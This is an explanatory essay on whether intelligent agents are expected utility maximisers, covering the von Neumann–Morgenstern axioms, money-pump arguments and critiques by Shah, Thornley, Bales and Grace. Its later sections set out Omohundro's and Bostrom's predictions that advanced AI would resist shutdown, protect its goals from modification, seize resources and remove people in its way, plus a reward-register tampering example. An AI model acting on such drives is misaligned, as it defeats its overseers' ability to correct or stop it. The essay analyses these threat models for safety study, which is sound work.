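# Is intelligence utility maximisation, and where do an agent's goals come from?

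## What it means to call an agent a utility maximiser

In economics and artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, firm, animal or robot. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since actions rarely have certain results, theorists usually work with an expected utility maximiser, which weights each outcome's number by its probability and picks the option with the highest average. Much theory about advanced AI assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be an agent of this kind, with one utility function that stays the same over time. Other researchers think this is a poor description of intelligent agents, natural or artificial.

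### One robot, three descriptions

Take a robot that keeps a house warm. It reads thermometers, a carbon monoxide sensor and its own battery gauge, and it can turn a gas heater up or down, open a vent or drive to its charger. An observer could describe what it does in at least three ways.

On one description, the robot maximises expected utility, which puts comfort, gas use and frozen pipes on a single scale. Suppose it must set the heater before a night with a 30% chance of frost. If it sets the heater to low, the house is comfortable and burns little gas on a mild night (utility 10), but the pipes freeze on a frosty one (0). If it sets the heater to high, a mild night is stuffy and wasteful (7) and a frosty one is tolerable (8). The expected utility of "low" is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0, and that of "high" is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.3, so the robot chooses high. If the chance of frost fell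 below about 27%, it would choose low.

The same robot might instead keep several variables within limits: the living room between 18 and 22 degrees, the battery above 20%, and carbon monoxide below a safe level. When a reading leaves its range, the robot acts to bring it back. If two readings are out of range at once, it follows an order of priority, so it opens the vent to clear carbon monoxide even on a freezing night. The robot doesn't need to know how many degrees of warmth one per cent of battery is worth, and it treats 19 and 20 degrees as equally good.

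Alternatively, the robot runs a learned policy. A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. Engineers trained a neural network in thousands of simulated houses and strengthened whatever behaviour scored well. In the real house, the network takes in readings and outputs a heater setting. It turns the heater up at dusk because doing so scored well in training.

These descriptions overlap. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) includes a policy in its account of utility maximisation. The policy π(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a after history h, which is everything it has seen and done so far. Together with the agent's model of the world, π determines a probability Q(τ) for every trajectory τ, a complete course of events from start to finish. The utility function u assigns each trajectory a number, and the maximiser follows a policy that makes its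 expected utility, the sum of Q(τ) × u(τ) over all trajectories, as large as possible. Every agent has a policy, and the utility view adds that a maximiser has its policy because no other would give higher expected utility under its own model of the world.

### Reward, goal and utility

Reward is the number a training process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. Suppose that in the simulated houses the engineers gave one point for every minute the hall thermometer read between 19 and 21 degrees. Once the robot works in a real house, its network runs the same way whether or not anyone counts the points.

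A goal is an outcome that an agent steers towards in varied circumstances, changing its actions when obstacles appear. Levine's test for a thermostat is to connect it to a cooling unit in place of the heater. The room then gets colder and colder, because the thermostat responds to every drop in temperature with more cooling. A robot that noticed the rewiring and found another way to heat the house would much more plausibly have the goal of a warm house. Goal-directedness is the degree to which pursuit of a goal explains behaviour, and the thermostat has little of it.

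Suppose the hall door stood open in every simulated house. Warming the whole house would then earn exactly the same points as warming the air around the hall thermometer, so training could produce a robot with either goal. In a real house with the hall door shut, a robot with the whole-house goal would go on to heat the bedrooms, while one with the thermometer goal would leave them cold. Neither robot has the reward itself as its goal; a robot that did would look for a way to raise its count of points directly. Levine warns that, contrary to a common assumption, a trained agent often does not adopt its reward as its utility function, especially when it works in conditions unlike those of its training.

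The same gap can exist when a designer writes the utility function by hand. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) imagined a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility function is the number in the register, its best plan is to increase the number directly, without playing chess. That plan gains nothing if the utility function instead refers to games won in the world.

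A utility function also specifies more than a goal does. The goal of keeping a house warm leaves open how much gas is worth burning for an extra degree and how much risk of frost to accept. A utility function determines all such trade-offs, so two robots with the same goal can have different utility functions and make different choices in the same situation.

Most agents have more than one goal, and some goals serve others. The robot charges its battery because it can't heat rooms with a flat one. Charging is an instrumental goal, wanted for the sake of something else, while a final goal is wanted for its own sake. A goal system is all the drives, preferences and goals that guide an agent, together with its way of settling conflicts among them. For the robot that keeps variables within limits, this is the list of ranges plus the order of priority. In an expected utility maximiser, the utility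 function is the entire goal system. In a trained network, the goal system is whatever training left in the weights, and it may be hard to list.

### Three claims that share one sentence

"This agent maximises utility" can mean that a utility function describes the agent's choices, that the agent computes with one, or that the agent will come to resemble a maximiser as it improves. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

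On the as-if reading, calling an agent a utility maximiser means that a utility function can describe its choices, whatever goes on inside it. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supports this reading by deriving such a function from a few consistency conditions. How much the reading rules out depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is an entire history, the reading is trivial, because a function that gives 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to all others fits any behaviour. The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this point against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". The blog post *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agrees with Shah but treats the issue as more complex than he did. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed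 behavior* illustrates his point with a creature that only twitches, since twitching is the best it can do under some utility function. The same is true of a heating robot that spins in a corner all winter. If outcomes include only room temperature and gas burnt, however, some behaviour fits no utility function over those outcomes. An example is a robot that, on identical nights, prefers low heat to medium, medium to high, and high to low.

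On the mechanism reading, a utility maximiser represents utilities internally and uses them to choose. Testing this usually requires looking inside the agent. Behaviour alone will seldom settle it because, as Levine points out, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. A robot that runs the heater on high may rate frozen pipes as a disaster, or it may overestimate the chance of frost. If the robot's program contains a table of values that a planner consults, an engineer can halve the value of a comfortable night and see every choice that involves comfort shift to match. A trained network may contain no such table, or training may have produced something like one without anyone intending it.

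An agent can fit the as-if reading without fitting the mechanism reading, and vice versa. A well-trained network can choose consistently without storing any utilities, and a planner with a good utility table can keep making inconsistent choices if its search procedure is faulty.

One prediction is that agents become more like utility maximisers as they become more capable. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an influential early version of this prediction for AI. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008, argued that a system able to improve itself will tend to work out exactly what its goals are and to "represent them as economic utility functions". He explained the reasoning in a talk. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without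 being better off by their own lights. Rivals can profit from such flaws, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them, but only the ones that a competitor is currently exploiting. A machine that can rewrite its own code would have reason to look for every possible flaw and remove those it can fix without using too many resources. Omohundro concluded that, at the limit, such a machine behaves as a rational economic agent and needs its utility function to be explicitly represented and well protected.

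That argument moves from an as-if theorem to a prediction about self-improvement and then to a mechanism, and each step needs its own support. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who shares much of Omohundro's outlook, concedes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent which expects to meet no clever bookmakers loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs, and may save effort by leaving them alone. Levine predicts more cautiously that competition may select for agents that are well modelled as maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way. All of these versions depend on how much inconsistency harms an agent in its environment and how much effort consistency takes, and the theorem doesn't establish either.

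### What follows if the assumption holds

Omohundro asked what a powerful system would do even if its goal looked harmless. He argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, since a robot that is off plays no more chess, and that it would copy itself to other machines and take resources. He called such tendencies "drives". In a later post, *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) derived the drive for resources directly from expected utility, arguing that more resources usually allow better outcomes, so a maximiser will develop subgoals of getting them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. He recast the ideas as two theses.

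The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. There are minor exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold complex motives. The thesis is about which agents are possible and doesn't address which of them would be easy to build.

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that certain means are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The means Bostrom lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

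Together, the theses imply that a superintelligent machine built to calculate the decimals of pi could have reason to acquire resources without limit and to remove people who might get in its way. Both theses are about final goals, and neither mentions a utility function. Whether the agent is a maximiser affects how far it goes in pursuing its goal. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, an expected utility maximiser could still use extra resources to keep checking that there really are 32, because each check slightly raises the probability of success and it has no better use for the resources. The heating robot that keeps its rooms between 18 and 22 degrees has no such reason to continue once every reading is in range, so it stops.

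The predictions also depend on the goal staying the same. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) notes that most economic theory assumes this, treating an agent's utility function as unchangeable and set from outside the model. Omohundro and Bostrom defend the assumption by arguing that an agent will usually serve its present goals best by keeping them.

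### The rival accounts

A rival view describes intelligence as adaptive behaviour, which keeps an agent viable or effective as conditions change without maximising any single quantity. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) is a recent statement of this view. Heylighen takes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby the idea that achieving a goal means keeping many interconnected variables within desirable limits. From Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology, he takes the idea of a "vicarious selector", an internal mechanism that rejects a bad action before natural selection eliminates the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison kills it. Evolution added such selectors in layers, from cell membranes to pain to foresight. On Heylighen's account, each selector responds to its own aspect of the situation, and no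 part of the animal combines their outputs into one utility. Which selector prevails depends on circumstances. If an animal approaching food hears a twig crack, fear that had been overruled may take over and make it flee. Heylighen says that this value system aims at fitness, an organism's success in leaving descendants, but he claims that the aim is spread over a great many selectors and is not stored anywhere as a function to maximise.

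Another rival view is that an agent is a learned policy that does what its training reinforced, or what it predicts, and that any talk of its utilities is at best a summary of the result. Language models are the usual example. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word or word-fragment in a huge body of human text; in fine-tuning, further training shapes how it answers and acts. Heylighen describes the outcome as a system that picks plausible continuations of whatever text it receives, guided by values implicit in what people wrote, so that different prompts can draw out different and even inconsistent values. In a more formal view of agents as predictors, a goal is itself a kind of prediction that the agent acts to make true.

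The two questions to answer are how well utility maximisation describes existing agents and where an agent's goals come from. The first has three parts, one for each reading: whether agents' choices are consistent enough for a utility function to fit, whether anything inside them works like one, and whether the fit improves with capability. The second needs a separate answer because a utility function can record that the robot prefers a warm house to a cold one, but not how the robot came to prefer it.

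## Theorems that derive a utility function from consistent choice

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, anyone who knows enough about those preferences can build a utility function from them. Most people who later claimed that intelligent agents must be expected utility maximisers start from this theorem or a related one, then argue that breaking the conditions leaves an agent worse off.

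### The four axioms and the utility scale

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome is simply a lottery with one entry. Write A ≽ B if the agent counts A as at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A, or A ≻ B. If both hold, it is indifferent, or A ~ B. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The axioms apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

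- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An agent that likes a car at least as much as a bicycle, and a bicycle at least as much as a scooter, likes the car at least as much as the scooter.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. The agent will give up a sure B for a good enough chance of A, but will keep B if the risk of ending up with C is too high.
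- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every p strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that prefers A to B still does so when there is some chance that it will get C instead of either.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them. Such a function gives every outcome a number so that the agent considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high.

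Suppose an agent can win a car, a bicycle or nothing, and prefers them in that order. We give the car utility 1 and nothing utility 0. To find the bicycle's utility, we offer the agent a choice between a bicycle for certain and a gamble that yields either the car or nothing, and we vary the chance of winning the car. At 90% the agent takes the gamble, and at 20% it takes the bicycle. If it is indifferent at 60%, the bicycle's utility is 0.6.

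We can use that number to predict choices the agent has not yet faced, such as one between a 50% chance of the car and an 80% chance of the bicycle. The agent considers the bicycle exactly as good as a 60% chance of the car, and the axioms let us substitute one for the other inside a larger lottery. An 80% chance of the bicycle is therefore as good as an 80% chance of a 60% chance of the car, which is a 48% chance of the car, so the agent should prefer the 50% chance. In utilities, the 50% chance of the car is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the 80% chance of the bicycle is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

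The scale has no natural zero or unit. If we multiply every utility by 100 and add 50, nothing is worth 50, the bicycle 110 and the car 150. The chance of the car now has an expected utility of 100 and the chance of the bicycle 98, so the agent chooses as before. The bicycle's utility of 0.6 therefore summarises which risks the agent would run to get a car, not how much pleasure the bicycle would give. "Maximise expected utility" is also odd advice. An agent that satisfies the axioms already does it, because the numbers come from its own preferences, and an agent that breaks them has no utility function to maximise. The theorem is useful in practice because three numbers are enough to settle the choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over three prizes.

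Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem that derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

### Money pumps and the argument built on them

The theorem assumes that an agent satisfies the axioms but gives no reason why it should. The usual reason is that an agent that breaks them can lose things it values and get nothing in return.

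Suppose an agent prefers onions to pineapple on its pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give onions both a higher and a lower number than mushrooms. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes how the agent loses money. When it is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza, it pays a cent to switch to pineapple. The waiter then offers to replace the pineapple with onion for free, and the agent accepts. Finally, the waiter offers to replace the onion with mushroom, and the agent accepts again, so it ends up with the slice it started with and one cent less.

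This is a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defines a money-pump argument as one showing that an otherwise rational agent that violates some requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for what it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face. The foreknowledge matters because anyone can lose money when they don't know what is coming. Decision theorists also say that such an agent follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

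Violating independence can also be costly. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has utility 0, the first preference means that u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second means that 0.5 × u($1m) < 0.45 × u($5m). Doubling both sides gives u($1m) < 0.9 × u($5m), which contradicts the first preference.

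Yudkowsky turns this pattern into a money pump. A switch starts at A, which gives a certain million, and can be moved to B, which gives a 90% chance of five million. A coin toss will decide whether the agent gets to play. Before the toss, the agent faces a 50% chance of one million or a 45% chance of five million, so it pays a cent to move the switch to B. If it wins the toss, it faces a certain million or a 90% chance of five million, so it pays another cent to move the switch back to A. The agent would have been better off leaving the switch alone, whichever way the coin landed.

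He treats beliefs the same way. Suppose an agent assigns a 60% chance to a coin landing heads and a 70% chance to it landing tails. It will value a bet that pays 0.8 apples either way at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it will trade one apple for a bet that is guaranteed to pay only 0.8.

An agent's choices can imply consistent values that the agent would reject. Yudkowsky imagines Robert, a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives he saves. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If he buys the transplant but not the machine, he could have saved two more lives and kept $900,000 by doing the opposite. Once no such improvement remains, his spending looks as though he has a fixed price for a life, setting aside purchases that don't fit his budget. He might, for example, accept every option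 that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuse every option that costs more. Robert may never have thought of a price, and may think it taboo to name one.

Omohundro's forecast that self-improving machines will come to act like maximisers rests on cases like these. In his talk, he claimed that any other agent can be exploited, meaning that it loses resources without a benefit that, by its own values, makes up for the loss. Yudkowsky, who made a similar forecast, wrote of "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", and thought no rival to expected utility had comparable support. He allowed that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But he argued that a machine much more intelligent than people will probably look consistent to them, because they will fail to notice any remaining inconsistencies. He described his examples as intuitive arguments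 that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales finds three assumptions in this forecast: that an exploiter could profit from a violation of any of the axioms, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that knowing an AI acts like a maximiser helps people predict what it will do. He rejects all three as they stand, but thinks weaker versions may hold.

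### Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises something

Shah's utility function gives 1 to whatever the agent would do after each history and 0 to anything else. It therefore fits any behaviour, which counts against the assumption about prediction. No one can meaningfully exploit a robot that only twitches, or one that always picks the option labelled "A", because neither seems to want anything it could lose.

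Even an agent that loses money to a money pump fits some utility function. Bales describes an agent that pays a cent to swap an apple for a banana, a second cent to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Perhaps it values a banana more than an apple at time 1, a carrot more than a banana at time 2, and an apple more than a carrot at time 3. These preferences contain no cycle because each applies at a different time. The theorist can also adjust the agent's probabilities, which gives even more ways to fit a utility function to its choices.

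The objection matters for AI risk because people often worry that a machine with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Shah pointed out that this depends on the kind of function. If the function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, a slight error might be to give 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. He allowed that people may well build AI that pursues goals, but argued that the evidence for this has to come from facts about people and training, because the theorem provides none.

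Defenders usually reply by restricting what counts as an outcome. In Yudkowsky's examples, the agent cares about slices of pizza, pieces of fruit or lives, so a preference about when trades happen can't justify losing a cent on them. This restriction makes the theorem informative again, but it can easily go too far. If only the final state of the world mattered, anyone who paid to visit Paris and come home would have wasted the fares. Katja Grace of AI Impacts uses this example to show that people can sensibly want a whole sequence of events.

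Training offers some support for the restriction. If developers score a system on its results, a system that values circular trades for their own sake will score badly, and training will weaken any habit of spending resources on them. That is a good reason to expect trained systems to care about the kind of results that earn points. But the reason comes from how people train machines, so relying on it means accepting Shah's point that the theorem isn't enough. Bales suggests two other ways to narrow down an AI's utilities: studying systems that descend from current techniques, or arguing that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions.

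Another defence appeals to choices the agent would have made. The axioms concern every pair of lotteries at one moment, including pairs the agent is never offered. Suppose that right now the pizza eater would choose onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms and mushrooms over onions, if the waiter offered any of those pairs. The passage of time can't explain this cycle. Shah's function still fits these choices, however, because each offer creates a different history and the function can assign each history its own utility. The hypothetical choices form a cycle only if mushroom pizza counts as the same outcome whatever else was on the menu. That assumption is hard to reject for pizza, but it concerns what the agent cares about and doesn't follow from the axioms.

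Defenders can also ask whether a utility function makes prediction easier. A computer program that predicts the twitching robot by repeatedly printing "it twitches" is much shorter than one that models the world and searches for the history the robot's utility function ranks highest, and it is equally accurate. But working out how to win is an efficient way to predict a chess program's moves. On this test, only the chess program is usefully described as a maximiser. Shah replied that the test may reflect the observer's ignorance, since many people find it easiest to think of their laptop as having a goal.

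### Thornley on incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that agents that cannot be represented as expected utility maximisers are liable to follow dominated strategies. He examined the theorems that writers on AI cite. Those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey link axioms to utility functions but do not involve dominated strategies. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book arguments, which are money pumps for inconsistent probabilities, concern beliefs, not preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky takes to be the real argument for expected utility, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

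Completeness therefore needs separate support. Having to choose between two options doesn't make an agent's preferences complete, because Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference in two different ways. It may be indifferent, as between two pots of ten dollars, in which case adding a dollar to one pot makes the agent prefer it. Or it may have a preferential gap. Someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with a dollar.

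The agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), and has a gap between the album (B) and each version of the egg. No utility function can represent these preferences. Assigning B a higher or lower utility than either version of the egg would imply a preference the agent lacks, so B would need the same utility as both A+ and A, which is impossible because A+ must have a higher utility than A.

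An agent that has A+ may accept an offer to swap it for B, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. If it is then offered A for B, it may accept again and end up with the egg but no dollar. This is a dominated strategy, because the agent would have kept A+ by refusing both swaps.

But the agent's preferences don't force it to make the second swap. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+, it would then refuse A and keep B, the album. This policy protects the agent from every money pump against incomplete preferences. Thornley also proves that following it never requires the agent to act against a preference, assuming the agent can foresee the offers, reason backwards from the last one, and keep its strict preferences transitive. Suppose the policy did require this, so that the agent had to keep B although it preferred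 A to B. Since the agent prefers A+ to A, by transitivity it would also prefer A+ to B. Both outcomes available after giving up A+ would then be worse than A+, so an agent that foresaw the offers would not have given it up.

A simpler cautious policy, trading only for something strictly better than what you have, works less well. An agent following it would keep A+ in the case above. But if it starts with A and can swap A for B, and then B for A+, it refuses the first swap and stays with A, although it could have had A+. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, proposes another rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, which considers every coherent way of filling in the missing rankings. He argues that it escapes one published money pump of a weaker kind.

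Gustafsson would reply that the policy is irrational. As Thornley explains, Gustafsson holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. Once A+ is gone, it can't count against taking A, and the agent has no preference for B over A. If taking A is permissible at that point, the agent's mistake must have been giving up A+. Gustafsson builds on this to design a stricter money pump, in which incomplete preferences force the agent into a loss. Thornley responds that a forecast about AI needs a different premise, that advanced agents will actually ignore options they have turned down. A machine that can remember those options, and avoids money pumps by doing so, has a reason not to ignore them. This seems right as a reply to a prediction about behaviour, even if Gustafsson is right about rationality.

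Critics also noticed that the policy gradually makes the agent act more as if its preferences were complete. Once it has refused A+, it treats B as if it were better than A. After enough refusals, its remaining choices might fit a utility function. Thornley accepts this but says it happens only after the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which may take a very long time or never happen.

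Shah thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd, since English summaries of theorems often leave out assumptions, but he agreed with the substance. The remaining dispute is whether capable agents will have complete preferences. Some defenders find completeness reasonable and asked for an example of a powerful, useful system without it. A partnership in which each partner can veto any deal is a simple example, since it has no settled ranking of two deals when the partners disagree. An agent may also have a practical reason to leave gaps in its preferences, because comparing every pair of options takes effort, and filling gaps hastily may create cycles, which are easier to exploit than gaps. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour, though he doesn't argue the point in detail.

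If Thornley is right, agents with incomplete preferences may also escape Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, because those arguments all assume that preferences are complete.

### Whether an AI would avoid exploitation

Continuity raises a separate problem, because Bales finds no money pump against an agent that violates it but satisfies the other axioms. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B than any gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. It would pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk was 10%, 1%, 0.1% or any smaller amount. The agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. An AI that counted the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might choose this way. Bales notes that mathematicians have models of choice without continuity, and some without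 completeness either, but models with so few constraints may predict little. Another option is to assume continuity openly as a simplification.

Bales first gives the case that advanced AI would avoid exploitation. Developers will work hard to make systems competent, less competent systems will drop out, and AI will help to improve later AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these factors should reduce exploitability, but he doubts that they would come close to eliminating it.

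Bales first points to companies, which face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, by two votes to one each time. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because the cycles rarely do much harm or because majority voting has other advantages. Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder, since an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales offers these points as suggestive only, and a board is a group of agents rather than a single agent.

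Immunity to money pumps is also less useful than it appears. To pump an agent, someone has to know about its cyclic preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right things to trade. An AI with cyclic preferences among rare minerals can't be pumped this way by someone who has no minerals. Would-be exploiters also have easier methods, which work even on an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom. Fraudsters use false information, and employers and states use economic power or threats.

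Immunity also has drawbacks. Developers could put the effort they spend on consistency into a better understanding of financial markets instead, which might protect the system from larger losses. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable for an agent that describes the world in fine detail, although it could use coarser descriptions or approximations. Bales adds a less obvious drawback, which arises if an AI builds its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make its successor consistent, it must remove or reverse one of these preferences, so it might build one that prefers A to C. That successor would pay to exchange C for A. The original AI prefers C, so it would regard this as paying to make things worse.

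Bales concludes that these drawbacks plausibly outweigh the benefits of complete immunity. He still thinks competition and training push AI towards approximately consistent choice, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. Such an AI might act like a maximiser in most of its dealings with humans and remain inconsistent elsewhere. This is close to what Yudkowsky expected people to see.

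### What a pressure towards coherence needs

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function but thinks Shah concluded too much from this. In the AI Impacts post that introduced the trip to Paris, she argues that an inconsistent agent may look consistent from outside and still have a reason to change. For example, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, but they will probably settle the disagreement eventually and drive off.

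Her more practical case is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user. It accepts a basic membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It ends up paying $6 for a worse membership than the $5 one it started with. An observer could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence highest. But suppose the program's goals are a good membership and more money for its user, and it weighs the two differently from one choice to the next. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, and correcting the weights would change what it does.

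For this reason Grace recasts the debate in terms of probability. Shah showed that no behaviour is impossible for a maximiser, which leaves open whether some behaviours become more likely as agents grow more consistent. A pressure towards coherence could act through the agent itself, through the people or selection processes that shape it, or through competition with more consistent rivals. When an agent has to reform itself, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives roughly four conditions:

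- The agent can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become consistent. It might instead decide that losing the money was fine, since each trade was good.
- It can alter its own preferences.

The agent must also have preferences, in some sense that allows its own choices to frustrate them. A heating robot that swings between settings and wears out a valve may have no record of the wear, so it never detects a problem. Its owner gets the repair bill and can have an engineer change the program. Similar conditions apply to the owner, but the owner wants the robot to serve the owner's preferences and need not care about consistency itself.

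Grace also expects the pressure to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will more likely settle on about twelve than develop an unrelated goal. It then wastes less on trades that undo each other, so it should pursue much the same aims more effectively. Similarly, a company that rotates among three chief executives with conflicting plans gets less done than one that keeps any one of them.

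Grace presents these as plausible guesses, and they depend on how the repair works. An agent could also remove a conflict by ceasing to care about one side of it. Nobody has measured how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that humans still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture, but she warns against assuming the same of machines, which might be easier to reform.

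### What the theorems establish for each claim

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that, once the outcomes are specified, a utility function describes an agent's choices if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms. Unless outcomes can be whole histories, we can test whether an agent has such a function in the way the bicycle example suggests, by estimating utilities from some choices and checking whether they predict others.

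The theorems provide no evidence that an agent computes with utilities. Robert's spending is consistent with a price per life, even though he may refuse to think about one. An agent could avoid Thornley's money pump by keeping a list of the options it has refused, without using any numbers.

Money pumps are relevant to whether agents come to resemble maximisers as they improve, because they identify mistakes that agents might stop making. They don't show that agents will stop making all of these mistakes, and incomplete preferences may not be a mistake. The best-supported forecast is only that agents who care about results will tend to become more consistent in trades they make often, where inconsistency does enough harm for them or their makers to notice and fix it.

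## Arguments about whether an advanced agent's goals stay fixed

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms constrain an agent's preferences at one moment, but not how those preferences change over time. A heating robot could care only about comfort on Monday and only about saving gas on Tuesday, and satisfy all four axioms on both days. Conversely, the pizza eater with cyclic preferences could keep them for life and never have a utility function. The axioms therefore don't show that advanced agents will keep their final goals. Omohundro and Bostrom gave a separate argument for that forecast.

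### The goal-preservation argument

Bostrom calls the tendency to protect one's final goals "goal-content integrity". The argument for it has four steps:

1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. It ranks its present options by how well they serve that goal.
3. What it does later will depend on the goals it has later.
4. A later self with the same goal will usually do more for that goal than a later self with a different one.

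So the agent usually has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals. But it can change its instrumental goals to serve those same final goals. For example, an agent that finds a cheaper steel supplier will drop its plan to buy from the old one.

Suppose an agent values only paperclips. It expects 100 paperclips if it keeps this goal and 10 if it switches to valuing staples, because its later self would use most of the steel for staples. The agent chooses using its current goal, so it gives the staples no weight, however much its later self would value them. If someone offers it x paperclips for switching, it compares 10 + x with 100 and accepts only if x is more than 90.

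Threats work in the same way. Suppose that if the agent refuses to switch, there is a probability p that someone destroys it before it makes any paperclips. Refusing is then worth 100 × (1 − p), which is less than the 10 it gets from switching when p is above 0.9, so the agent gives in. Omohundro expected a chess robot to resist having checkers added to its utility function, since it would then play less chess, but he thought agents in desperate situations would accept changes to their goals. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones.

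Bostrom thinks goal preservation is, in a sense, more fundamental than survival. A software agent that can copy itself has little reason to care whether one particular copy survives, as long as another copy with the same goal does.

He also allows four exceptions. An agent may adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that potential partners who can inspect its goals will trust it and make deals they would otherwise refuse. It may change its goals to please or frustrate others who care what those goals are. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent moved by compassion. Finally, it may delete part of its utility function if that part would affect its choices too rarely to justify the storage or processing it needs.

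In each exception the agent judges the change by the goals it has beforehand, as the paperclip agent does. Some human cases are harder to fit into this pattern. Bostrom mentions people who don't particularly like children but decide to have one, predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Perhaps they already want to become someone who cares in that way, or want the experience of being a parent and accept the new goal as part of it. He also suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are.

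### Judging the future by a present goal

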